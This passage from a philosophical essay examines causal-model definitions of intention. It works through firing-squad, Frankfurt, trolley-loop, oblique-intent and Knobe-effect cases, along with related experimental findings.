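Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, replace the marks with an operation on causal models. They take two copies of a model with the same background conditions. One describes what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the other what happens when she acts. Her action in the second copy is a function of some *effect* in the first. They call the result a *structural final model*.

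Suppose that a room is warm if the weather is warm or the heater is on, and that the heater stays off unless someone intervenes. An agent turns it on exactly when the room would otherwise be cold.

| | Weather warm | Heater on | Room warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold day, no agent** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cold day, agent acts** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Warm day, no agent** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Warm day, agent leaves the heater off** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

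An observer sees only the second and fourth rows. In those rows, the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold, although the original causal model contains no link between weather and heater. Compagno and Zennaro take such an unexpected dependence as a sign that an agent has intervened, if the causal model is otherwise correct. An agent may still be present when there is no such dependence.

Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they do not assume that the agent is rational or chooses the best action. They do assume that she knows the true causal structure, though they suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. Their method cannot distinguish a person from a thermostat, because both would produce the same data. Compagno acknowledges this problem for final models in general and would reserve them for behaviour that has no simpler explanation.

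### Is the charge of backward causation fair?

Compagno and Zennaro's main objection to representing an intention by a variable is that it creates a loop. The agent turns on the heater because of the room's temperature, and the heater changes that temperature. In a diagram, the arrows run from temperature to intention to heater and back to temperature. Compagno and Zennaro say this makes possible *backward causation*, in which an effect influences its own cause.

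The loop disappears if we distinguish the temperature before the action from the temperature after it. The room is cold at six o'clock, so the agent turns on the heater, and the room is warm at seven. Compagno and Zennaro accept that adding times removes the loop, but they want a method that also works on data without times. Wanting such a method is a good reason to use their twin model, but it does not show that intentions cannot be causes.

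A deeper version of the objection is that the agent lights the fire for the sake of heat that does not exist yet, and future heat cannot influence a present action. A causal theorist can reply that the action is caused by her *representation* of the heat, which she has before she acts. Ana's case strongly supports this reply. After the insurer cancels her policy, there will never be a payout, so a future payout cannot cause her to go to the garage. Her expectation of a payout can, because she already has it when she goes.

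Models built in this way need no loop. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), an agent's stable preferences give rise to a desire. The desire and her beliefs about which places are closed determine her goal, which in turn determines her route, so all the arrows run forwards. Compagno himself writes that "the (wanting of the) effect" produces the action, which a causal theorist could accept.

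The argument that causes do not select among their effects has a similar answer. An intention can cause something without being an intention to bring it about. If Ana's intention causes the fire, it also helps to cause the smoke in her neighbour's washing, which she does not intend. The intention selects the money by representing it, just as the man at the switch wanted light and had no thought of the prowler.

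Compagno and Zennaro's criticism also does not apply to all the models they target. They say Ward and colleagues' models break the rule against loops, but in those models arrows run from the decision to the outcome and on to the agent's utility, and none has to run back from the outcome to the decision. Intention is not a variable in these models either, because we work it out by comparing policies. In this respect, Ward and colleagues' definition resembles Compagno's marks.

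"If she did not want heat, she would not light the fire" has the form of a but-for test, with wanting as the cause and lighting as the effect. Compagno denies that it is causal, on the ground that wanting is part of how we describe the action, not a separate event. Davidson's question about "because" remains open, and his reply to his earlier opponents applies here too. Redescribing an injury as a burn says what caused it, so redescribing an action in terms of what the agent wants does not rule out the wanting as a cause.

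The intentional counterfactual is also true of the nervous climber, who would have kept his grip if he had not wanted to get rid of the weight. Compagno sets deviant cases aside in a footnote, arguing that we understand actions through general practices and that statisticians often predict better when they ignore extreme outliers. That is sensible for someone studying when people heat their homes, but it would not help a court decide whether this climber killed his companion intentionally. A researcher cannot use a final model to answer that question, because they must decide that the loosening of the climber's hand was an action before marking it *do*.

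## Whether one can intend what one believes will happen anyway

Both causal-model definitions ask what an agent would do if we guaranteed an outcome. Suppose she is already certain of the outcome, whatever she does. Our guarantee then adds nothing, so it cannot remove her reason to act, and it seems to follow that she does not intend the outcome. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, on which an agent intends only the members of minimal sets of outcomes, the argument has four steps:

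1. The agent is certain that an outcome O will come about whatever she does, and that it would still do so if we fixed any of the other outcomes.
2. Take any set that contains O and would remove her reason to act if we fixed everything in it.
3. Leave O out and fix the rest. O comes about anyway, so fixing the rest also removes her reason to act.
4. The set was therefore not minimal, and the same goes for every other set that contains O.

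The clause in step 1 about fixing other outcomes matters when there is a backup. If we fix that Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy again, whereas the sun will rise whatever else we fix. This is how Suzy could intend to break the bottle to spare Billy's sore shoulder, despite Ward and colleagues' corollary that nobody intentionally causes an outcome they cannot influence.

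### The firing squad

A soldier in a firing squad wants the prisoner dead. The death is worth 100 to him, firing subtracts 1, and he never misses. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all the others miss, firing is worth 99 and holding fire is worth 95, so he fires. If the death were guaranteed whatever he did, holding fire would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to fire, so he intends the death when he fires. If the others never miss, holding fire is already worth 100, and he has no reason to fire even though he wants the prisoner dead.

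Now suppose that the army pays him 5 for firing, which makes firing worth 104. The table shows the value of holding fire.

| Chance that the others miss | Nothing fixed | Pay fixed | Death fixed | Both fixed | He intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 100 | 100 | 105 | the pay and the death |
| 1% | 99 | 104 | 100 | 105 | the pay |
| 0% | 100 | 105 | 100 | 105 | the pay |

When the other shooters are certain to hit the prisoner, a shooter who wants both the pay and the prisoner's death intends only the pay. He wants the prisoner dead as much as he would if the others might miss, and he does exactly the same thing.

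The answer changes when the others have a 1 per cent chance of missing, before he is certain that they will hit. Firing then adds 0.01 to the probability of the death, and that increase is worth 1 to him, which just offsets what he loses by firing. If the others are more likely to miss than that, he would fire for the death alone. The reason that the death gives him weakens gradually, from 5 to 1 to 0, and only the yes-or-no answer jumps. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame has no such jump. The unpaid soldier would lose nothing by holding fire, so his degree of blameworthiness for the death is the amount by which firing makes it more likely.

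The answer seems to explain correctly why the paid soldier fires. If asked, he could truthfully say that he did it for the money, since the prisoner was going to die anyway. This would not excuse him. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, he may kill intentionally without acting in order to kill.

Suppose instead that nobody pays him, the others never miss, and being the one who kills the prisoner is worth an extra 10 to him. Firing is then worth 109 and holding fire 100. Fixing the death makes no difference, but fixing that his own bullet kills makes holding fire worth 110. He therefore intends that his bullet kill the prisoner, but not that the prisoner die. These are consistent because the death by itself gives him no reason to fire. The calculation also requires imagining that his bullet kills someone while he holds his fire, which is the kind of senseless combination that Ashton objected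 to.

Ward and colleagues' definition has an odder consequence because it assesses intention separately for each setting. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the others miss, the unpaid soldier's whole reason to fire comes from the settings in which they miss, so he intentionally causes the death only in those. In the other 95 per cent of cases, when the others hit too, he does not intentionally cause the death. This conclusion is reasonable for a spy whose signal never arrived, but much less attractive for a man who shot a prisoner in order to kill him.

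Voters are a hard case for both definitions. Suppose a woman thinks her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding an election. She values her candidate's victory at 1,000, doing her duty at 2, and the trip to the polling station at −1. Her chance of deciding the election adds only 0.001 in expected value, so she votes because of her duty. Under both definitions, she then intends only to do her duty, yet many people in her position would say that they vote to get their candidate elected. Perhaps they overestimate their influence or are thinking of what they and their fellow supporters do together.

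Thinking about the group also helps with the firing squad. If ten soldiers are all paid to shoot and each is certain that the others will, ten well-aimed bullets hit the prisoner and nobody intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with blame. In their example, many fishermen each rightly expect the others to overfish, so each makes little difference to the collapse of the stocks and deserves so little blame that even the total is small. They suggest also treating the fishermen as a single agent, who could have saved the fish and so is almost fully to blame. A squad treated this way could have spared the prisoner by holding its fire. But to say that it intended the death, we would also need its utilities, and it is not obvious that ten men who each want their pay have any as a group.

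### Frankfurt's case

The best-known example of a waiting backup comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink, and Smith dies without Black having to act.

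They count the poisoning as an actual cause of Smith's death, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, "although he intends to kill him". The claim about blame follows from their formula, because the poisoning did not make the death any more likely. Whether the claim about intention follows depends on whose probabilities we use.

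They allow the probabilities used to assign blame to differ from the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, we should judge her by what she would have believed had she read them. Intention, however, depends on what the agent actually believes, and they describe Jones as unsure about Black. In many versions of the story, Jones does not know that Black is there. Suppose the death is worth 100 to Jones and poisoning has a disutility of 1 for him. If he has never heard of Black, he thinks that poisoning is worth 99 and not poisoning is worth 0. Guaranteeing the death would raise the value of not poisoning to 100, so he intends the death. Both of their claims are therefore true when Black's success is certain from our point of view but Jones has no idea of it.

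If Jones himself is certain about Black, the answer depends on how he values the alternative. Suppose he would hate to shoot anyone, so shooting Smith would reduce his utility by 10. Poisoning is still worth 99, and the table shows the value of not poisoning.

| What we fix | Value of not poisoning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Smith dies | 90 |
| Jones does not shoot | 0 |
| Both | 100 |

Jones loses his reason to use the poison only if both the death and the avoidance of a shooting are fixed, so he intends both. But if shooting would cost him 1, the same as poisoning, both options are worth 99 and he has no reason to prefer the poison. By the definition, he then intends nothing by using it. If somebody also pays him 5 to use the poison, he intends only the payment. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's claim is not true of every Jones who is certain of Black.

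A little doubt is enough to restore the intention. If shooting would make the outcome worth 1 less to Jones, nobody pays him, and he gives Black a 95 per cent chance of success, not poisoning is worth about 94. Guaranteeing the death raises this to just over 99, so he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think such doubt is realistic. In another of their examples, Jones votes for Smith, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. They say we may think the army very likely to succeed, but it would be unreasonable to treat this as certain.

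### Believing that one will be a cause

The problem with backups suggests weakening the requirement so that the agent need only believe that her action will be an actual cause of the outcome. Suzy and Jones can both meet this requirement, no matter how sure they are that their backups would work.

The firing squad case needs a further adjustment, because when several fatal bullets arrive together, only the shots taken together are an actual cause, and each shot is *part of a cause*. An earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe, quantifies each contribution. A voter's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before hers became decisive. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides, so each voter has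 a degree of 1/6. Similarly, a soldier in a squad of ten good shots has a degree of 1/10, because the other nine would have to miss before his bullet mattered.

If intending an outcome requires believing that one will be part of a cause of it, one still cannot intend the sunrise by eating breakfast, since breakfast contributes nothing to it. But this belief is not enough for intention. Ana knows that her match will be a cause of the smoke in her neighbour's washing, yet she does not intend the smoke. We could exclude her case by also requiring that the agent want the outcome, but this would not exclude the paid soldier. He wants the prisoner dead and knows that his shot will be part of the cause, but he fires only for the money. He is like Davidson's man who wants to lose weight but exercises only to please a friend.

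Another possibility is to still ask what the agent would do, but to assume that there is no backup. Suppose that the broken bottle is worth 10 to Suzy, throwing is fun (worth 1) and tiring (worth −0.5), and she does not mind whether Billy throws. Throwing is worth 10.5, and not throwing is worth 10 because Billy would then break the bottle. Fixing the fun, so that she has it either way, makes not throwing worth 11, so on the original definition she throws only for fun. If we assume throughout that Billy does not throw, however, not throwing is worth 0, and it becomes better than throwing only if we fix both the fun and the shattering, so on this version she intends the shattering too.

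That correctly explains why she would throw if Billy were not there, but she knows he is there. A person can do the same thing for different reasons in different circumstances, and switching off the backup gives us the reasons she would have in circumstances she knows are not hers.

Belief in actual causation therefore works better as a necessary condition than as a replacement for the test. An outcome that is certain on every option cannot by itself give an agent a reason to choose one option over another, but the way it comes about can. For example, the Jones who hates guns was certain that the death would occur, but not that it would occur without a shooting.

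### Whether one must settle the matter

Philosophers have debated, mostly without causal models, a similar requirement that a person can intend only what she believes she settles. *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman, 1997) gives the example of an academic updating her CV. She can have the goal of winning a fellowship, but she can intend only to try to win it, because somebody else will decide.

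For Velleman, a matter is up to me if there is no right answer about it before I make up my mind. If I announce from my armchair that I am going for a walk, and the announcement gets me out of the chair, then I have helped bring the walk about rather than predicted one that would have happened anyway. A soldier who is sure his companions will kill a prisoner can only report that the prisoner will die, because that question already has an answer.

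This condition also implies that an assassin who takes a long shot does not intend to hit his target, since he cannot settle whether he hits. Velleman can accept this because he uses "intention" in a narrow sense, for plans and similar commitments. He grants that people also speak of acting "with the intention of" reaching a goal, and he does not apply the condition to goals. His condition therefore does not directly support a dependence requirement for the intention with which someone acts.

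*Intending, Settling, and Relying* (Alonso 2017) gives a common version of the condition, on which one may intend to do something only if one believes that one will do it if one intends to. Extended to outcomes in general, this version does not rule out intending the sunrise, since anyone sure that the sun will rise believes it will do so whether or not she intends it to. The condition requires the intention to be sufficient for the outcome, whereas under a dependence requirement, something the agent does must be necessary for it.

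Gilbert Harman, whose work Alonso discusses, distinguished *positive* from *negative* intentions in 1976. In the normal case, a positive intention is both necessary and sufficient for what the agent intends, while a negative intention is only sufficient. An example of a negative intention is intending to stay at home tonight. The person would have stayed at home anyway unless she had intended to do something else, so her intention serves mainly to keep her from doing something else. But Harman also holds that nobody can intend what she thinks is entirely outside her control.

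On Harman's view, a person can intend what will happen by default but not what will happen whatever she does. The dependence clause in stit logic makes roughly the same distinction, so Alex counts as intending to have beer on Saturday while he watches television. This is more plausible for plans than for the intention with which someone acts. An intention to stay at home is useful when a friend calls with an invitation, even if it explains nothing the person does before the call.

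### Two people and one outcome

Velleman raised the settling condition because it seems to make shared intentions impossible. Suppose you and I are going to lift a heavy sofa. If I intend that *we* lift it, I must take myself to settle that we will, including your part. But if your part is up to you, I have not settled it. Shared intention therefore seems to require each of us to settle what the other does.

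Bratman replied in a paper called *I Intend That We J*, where J stands for any joint activity. A later statement of the reply, by Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, asks us to suppose that you and I both believe three things, and that this is common knowledge between us:

- Each of us intends that we lift the sofa.
- Each of us will keep this intention only as long as he knows that the other has it too.
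- If we both have the intention, we will lift the sofa as a result, and otherwise we will not.

My intention then leads to the lifting partly by keeping yours in place, and yours does the same for mine. So each of us can correctly think that his own intention settles the matter. Velleman left his objection in print but added a note that Bratman had refuted it. He still thought that sharing a decision needed explaining, and preferred a solution based on Margaret Gilbert's work. On that account, when each of us says "I will if you will", the two statements together form a single intention that we both hold.

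Bratman's conditions also help with overdetermined outcomes. Suppose two gunmen never miss, and each assigns a utility of 100 to the victim's death and -1 to firing. If each is certain that the other will fire regardless, dropping out is worth 100 and taking part is worth 99, so neither has a reason to take part. But suppose each will go ahead only as long as he knows that the other will. If one drops out in time for the other to hear of it, the victim lives, so dropping out is worth 0. If the death were guaranteed, dropping out would be worth 100, more than taking part. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, each man therefore takes part in order to kill, although either bullet would be enough. The ten soldiers differ because each would fire whatever the others decided.

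This works only while the gunmen still have time to respond to each other. After that, the death no longer depends on each of them, so the definition no longer counts it as a reason for pulling the trigger.

Alonso agrees with the general structure of Bratman's reply but thinks that requiring belief is too strict. He imagines inviting Maria, an excellent but indecisive dancer, to dance the tango with him on Saturday. He has no idea whether she will agree, so he does not believe that his intention will settle whether they dance. He thinks he can still intend that they dance, as long as he *relies* on his intention to settle it. To rely on something is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. In a case like this, reliance can be justified if it serves one's ends and there is not sufficient evidence against what one relies on. A smoker who has failed to quit before can therefore intend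 to quit now without believing that he will succeed.

Reliance might also explain why people act to "make sure" of something they are already almost certain will happen. A soldier may think it 99.9 per cent likely that the others will hit, and may rely on this when he plans his afternoon, but refuse to rely on it when he decides whether to fire. He would naturally say that he fired to make sure the prisoner died. With the numbers used earlier, the extra chance of the death adds only 0.1 to his expected utility and firing has a disutility of 1, so the definition cannot count the death as his reason. It applies the same probabilities to all his choices, so it cannot represent his refusal to rely on the others' aim in this one.

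## Means, side effects and the choice of variables

The soldiers in the firing squad all wanted the prisoner dead. Moral philosophers and lawyers argue more often about deaths that an agent foresees but does not want. Their standard example is the *trolley problem*, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one man on a side track. Most people think it is permissible for her to pull the lever. A common explanation is that she intends to save the five but not to kill the man.

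Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test supports this explanation. The test is to find what we would have to guarantee to remove the bystander's reason to act. Suppose she values each death at −1 and the effort of pulling at −0.1, so pulling is worth −1.1 overall.

| What we fix | Value of not pulling |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 |
| The man dies | −6 |
| The five survive | 0 |

Only the survival of the five removes her reason to pull, so the man's death is a side effect.

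The answer changes if the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Not pulling is then worth −15, or −10 if we guarantee that the five survive, −6 if we guarantee that the man dies, and −1 if we guarantee both. Only guaranteeing both removes her reason to pull, so she intends both the five's survival and the man's death, which is now a means of saving the ten.

An agent's own later actions can also be means. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised a layout with one person on the main track, five on the side track, and nobody on a third track that branches off the side track. An agent who throws the first switch seems to be killing five people to save one. But she would not have thrown it if the main track had been empty, and she would not throw the second switch if the side track were empty. Their definition therefore implies that she intends to throw both switches and save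 all six people.

### The loop

In a version that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1985, the side track loops back and rejoins the main track before it reaches the five. A diverted trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the loop, whose body will stop it, so the bystander now needs the trolley to hit the man.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this with three variables: TH (the trolley hits the man), D (the man dies) and TS (the trolley stops before it reaches the five). The equations are D = TH and TS = TH. With the same utilities as before, pulling is again worth −1.1.

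| What we fix | Value of not pulling |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 |
| The man dies | −6 |
| The trolley stops | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 |

If the trolley were guaranteed to hit the man, he would die and the trolley would stop, so she would have no reason to pull. She would also have no reason to pull if only the trolley's stopping were guaranteed. She therefore intends the hit and the stop. She does not intend the death, because guaranteeing it would not help save the five, and no minimal set contains it.

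Now suppose the modeller uses a single variable, D, for the man being hit and killed, with the equation TS = D. Guaranteeing his death then stops the trolley, which makes not pulling worth −1. The definition therefore implies that she intends to kill him, although her wishes and the layout of the tracks have not changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and conclude that intention depends on the model, just as causation and blame do. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Ward and colleagues' definition depends on the model in the same way, because it also relies on guaranteeing the values of variables.

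### Closeness

The choice matters for the *doctrine of double effect*, a moral rule about actions with both good and bad effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it as permitting such an action if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and if the good outweighs the bad. The doctrine permits pulling the lever in the standard case but, with the single variable, forbids it in the loop.

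With separate variables, the verdict on the loop case depends on whether being hit by a trolley counts as a bad effect in itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the intended hit as an intention to harm. But a defender of the bystander could divide the hit further, into the impact and the injuries it causes, so that the bystander intends the impact but not the injuries. With enough variables, almost any harm that someone uses as a means becomes a side effect of something harmless.

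Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. In Philippa Foot's famous 1967 example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers behind him will drown in rising water unless they clear the exit with dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse. Jonathan Bennett later described a bomber who attacks civilians to demoralise the enemy, but who needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over. His claim that he does not intend their deaths is harder to dismiss, because he would not mind if they came back to life afterwards.

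In a causal model, each excuse amounts to splitting one variable into two. So we need to know when a modeller may do that.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing variables that match the agent's own concepts. This fits the general approach, in which the model represents the agent's beliefs, but it favours people who draw fine distinctions. An explorer with a philosophical education could imagine, at least for a moment, that the man survives in pieces, and would then intend less than his companions. Almost anyone can imagine a man surviving a collision with a trolley, so the single variable would rarely be appropriate in the loop case.

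A stricter rule, familiar from the philosophy of causation, is that two variables are distinct only if each can be set independently of the other. Nobody can be in pieces and alive, so being in pieces and being dead must share a single variable, and the explorers intend the man's death. People do sometimes survive being hit by trolleys, so the hit and the death are separate variables, and the bystander intends only the hit. This rules out the least plausible excuses, but Bennett's bomber can still say that he did not intend any deaths.

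We can also look at what the agent would do next. If the trolley hit the man and stopped, and he was still breathing, the bystander would call an ambulance. Louis, who bombed a lunch table to get his inheritance, would look for another way to kill his cousin if his cousin survived. Bratman points out that people keep track of what they intend and try again after failing, which supports using separate variables in the loop.

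If that is right, the better objection to pulling the lever in the loop is that the bystander deliberately uses the man to stop the trolley, knowing that this will harm him, not that the bystander intends to kill him. Warren Quinn revised the doctrine along these lines in 1989. His version needs the hit to be intended, and the definition counts it as intended however finely the modeller divides up its consequences.

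### The student's job

The choice of variables can also cause trouble when nobody gets hurt. In an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student can study for an exam. If she studies, she will get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying itself is worth −1 to her, the grades 10 and the job 10, so the total is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

Guaranteeing the job makes not studying worth 10, which is not enough to change her mind. Guaranteeing the grades alone makes not studying worth 20, because the job follows from the grades. That is enough to change her mind, so no minimal set contains the job. The definition implies that she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree is wrong.

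They solve the problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. This feeling, rather than the grades, is now worth 10. Guaranteeing either the feeling or the job makes not studying worth 10, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. Both therefore belong to a minimal set, and she intends both. She still intends the grades, which would bring about the feeling and the job.

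The extra variable helps only because the value has moved from the grades to the feeling. If the student values good grades for their own sake, not studying is still worth only 10 when the feeling and the job are guaranteed, and the definition again implies that she does not intend the job. The answer also depends on how hard she has to work. If the effort of studying were worth −12, studying would be worth 8 overall. Guaranteeing the job would then be enough to stop her studying, so she would intend the job.

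These results suggest a problem beyond the choice of variables. Guaranteeing an outcome also guarantees whatever follows from it. This is what we want for a means, since the hit matters to the bystander only because it stops the trolley. But it also means that one end can hide another when the first leads to the second.

One possible repair has two steps. First, we find the agent's ends by guaranteeing outcomes without letting their consequences follow. Guaranteeing only the grades or only the job makes not studying worth 10, and not studying is worth more than studying only when both are guaranteed, so both are ends. Second, we count something as a means if the action affects it and if guaranteeing it and letting its consequences follow would bring about one of these ends. In the loop, stopping the trolley is then an end, hitting the man is a means, and his death is neither. The student's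 model no longer needs the extra variable, but the bystander's model still needs separate variables for the hit and the death.

### Side effects that are almost certain

Ashton discusses a plane owner who bombs his own aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. In Ashton's model, the payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value, say −20, so bombing the plane is worth 80. If we guaranteed the payout, he would go shopping, for a total of 101. If we guaranteed only the deaths, he would still bomb the plane. Under the definition, then, the owner is right that he did not intend to kill anyone.

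Few people would want a court to acquit a defendant of murder because the death he caused was only a side effect of his plan. English law deals with such cases through *oblique intent*, under which an almost certain side effect can count as intended even if the defendant did not desire it. Following *R v Woollin*, judges tell juries that they may infer intention only if the defendant's actions made death or serious injury a "virtual certainty" and he knew it. The Law Commission has published a draft clause that covers a result the defendant knows would ordinarily occur if he achieved his purpose. In the United States, the Model Penal Code has a separate category for people who cause a result "knowingly", meaning that they are aware it is practically certain.

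Ashton adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent intends some outcome by doing an action, and choose a threshold C between 0 and 1. She obliquely intends a different outcome if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The probability of that outcome, given that she does the action, is greater than C.
- The probability of that outcome, given that she does the action *and* gets what she intends, is greater than C.

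The second condition covers the case of an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, so the owner does not meet the first condition. But he gets paid only if the plane explodes, and then the passengers die. He therefore obliquely intends their deaths, just as an assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss directly intends to kill. Neither condition refers to utilities, so a court could apply this part of the definition without knowing them.

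However, neither condition requires the side effect to depend on the action. The woman who eats breakfast before dawn intends to satisfy her hunger and is certain that the sun will rise, so under the first condition she obliquely intends the sunrise, if the model has a variable for it. Under the second, a farmer who plants a crop that grows only if it rains obliquely intends the rain, because it must have rained if she gets her harvest. The direction in *Woollin* avoids both results because it covers only what was certain *as a result of* the defendant's actions. Ashton's definition could avoid them too, by requiring that the action make the side effect more likely than some alternative action would have.

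The main argument for counting such side effects as intended is that, as Ashton says, anyone could otherwise claim that a crime was only a side effect of something else. Oblique intent also makes closeness less important in court. The explorers with the dynamite know that the fat man will die, so they intend his death at least obliquely, however they describe their plan.

But the bystander at the ordinary side track also knows the man there will die. If foreseeing a death is enough for intending it, she intends to kill in both versions of the trolley problem, and intention can no longer explain why people judge them differently. Surgeons pose the same problem, since they know they will wound their patients. Ashton replies that other principles can excuse a surgeon, including the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine can excuse the surgeon only if "intend" excludes oblique intent, because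 it never permits an agent to intend the bad effect.

It therefore seems better to distinguish the two notions, as the Model Penal Code does. The plane owner did not plant the bomb in order to kill, and a definition of the intention with which someone acts should reflect this. He is still to blame for the deaths. He is highly blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which does not require intention, because he made the deaths far more likely when he could have gone shopping instead.

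### Judging what an action was for

In most experiments on how people attribute intentions, participants judge either whether a person did something *in order to* bring about a result or whether the person brought about the result *intentionally*. Answers to the two questions follow different patterns.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants the "in order to" question about Hank, who throws a switch to divert a trolley. They also asked whether his action was permissible. Participants were more likely to say it was when he saved more lives and ended fewer, and less likely when he killed his brother instead of a stranger. The model predicts these answers by giving a weight of 0.8 to the probability that Hank meant harm and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved.

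They did not test the loop case but relied on earlier findings that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop than with an ordinary side track. Their definition could explain this, since the agent intends the hit in the loop but not on the side track. Cushman and Young (2011) provide some support for this kind of explanation. They found that the difference between means and side effects affects moral judgments by affecting judgments about intention, and that it also affects nonmoral judgments.

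### The chairman and the environment

In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment and starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Shepard and Wolff (2013), in *Intentionality, Evaluative Judgments, and Causal Structure*, report that 82 per cent of Knobe's participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment and the chairman was equally indifferent, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

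Neither direct nor oblique intent predicts this *Knobe effect*. The chairman directly intends neither the harm nor the help, because he would start the programme for the profits whatever happened to the environment. In each version of the story he is certain of the outcome, so he obliquely intends both.

One explanation is that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, dispute this on the basis of six studies. Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing (2012), in *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment*, instead explain the effect by how people reason about causes. They use a probabilistic network that connects mental states, actions and consequences. In their model, people infer what an agent wanted partly from the action and partly from the agent's character. The model predicts that people will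 reason from the action only when they know the agent's main aim. Three experiments supported this prediction, and the model fitted people's judgments reasonably well without adjustable parameters.

Shepard and Wolff tested whether the badness of the outcome matters by separating it from the pressure on the agent. They gave 32 students stories about unjust rules. In one, a church bans interracial couples from its events, and a deacon who cares only about musical talent invites an interracial couple. In the matching version, his choice happens to obey the rule. On a scale from −4 to 4, participants on average rated the claim that agents intentionally broke such rules at 1.67 and the claim that they intentionally obeyed them at −0.62, although they thought obeying was worse. Shepard and Wolff conclude that people call an act intentional when the agent overcomes some pressure against it, and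 so in a sense causes himself to act.

### "Because she wanted it to"

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, offer a more general causal account. On their view, people think someone did X intentionally to the extent that her attitude towards X caused X in the ordinary way, through her decisions. Like Davidson's theory, theirs concerns what her state of mind causes, not what she believes about causes.

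Their account also explains the Knobe effect. People expect a chairman to care about the environment, so when they ask what caused the outcome, they imagine a chairman who does. That chairman would have stopped the harmful programme but would still have started the helpful one. The real chairman's indifference therefore affected whether the harm occurred, but not whether the help did. In a study of 198 people, participants rated the claim that his indifference caused the outcome at 7.23 out of 9 on average for the harm and 4.42 for the help. Their ratings of whether he acted intentionally were 7.26 and 3.06.

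Quillien and German tested the account on other cases too:

- **Everyday events.** They gave 195 people 19 short sentences, such as "Anne was sweating". Half rated whether Anne did it intentionally, and half rated whether it depended on her wanting it to happen. The correlation between the average ratings was 0.96.
- **Accidents.** They told 201 people about Alice, who is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when he steps in front of her car. If she recognised him and accelerated, the average rating for killing him intentionally was 6.78 out of 7. If she did not recognise him and braked too late, it was 2.76. Ratings of whether her desire caused his death fell from 6.17 to 3.48.
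- **Long shots.** They told 66 people about agents who succeed after expecting to fail, such as a bowler who thinks that the pins weigh 200 pounds each. The average rating for believing that they would succeed was 2.24, compared with 4.64 for acting intentionally.

The accident study is weaker evidence than it looks. Its two versions also differ in what Alice believes and in whether she chooses to hit Bob, so almost any theory would predict the result. The study of long shots is more useful because it counts against Cohen and Levesque's requirement that an agent believe she will succeed, at least as an account of "intentionally".

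### Two votes or one

Quillien and German's most distinctive result comes from a story about a committee. Mr A almost always votes for funding requests, and Mr B almost always votes against them. Today both vote yes, and a professor gets new computers. In one version both votes are needed, and in the other a single yes is enough. About 130 people rated out of 7 whether each man intentionally gave her the computers.

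| | Mr A (usually votes yes) | Mr B (usually votes no) |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes needed | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One vote enough | 5.39 | 4.83 |

People give an unusual event more weight as a cause when the outcome needs several events, and less weight when any one of them would be enough. Quillien and German predicted that ratings of "intentionally" would follow the same pattern, and the ratings did. If people simply regarded unusual behaviour as more intentional, Mr B would have had the higher rating in both versions.

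However, the men's beliefs about how much the outcome depends on their own votes would produce the same pattern. Suppose Mr A votes yes 90 per cent of the time and Mr B 10 per cent, and each knows this about the other. If funding requires both votes, Mr B can expect his yes to raise the chance of funding by 0.9, and Mr A can expect his to raise it by only 0.1. If one vote is enough, the numbers are reversed. In each version, the man with more reason to think his vote would matter got the higher rating.

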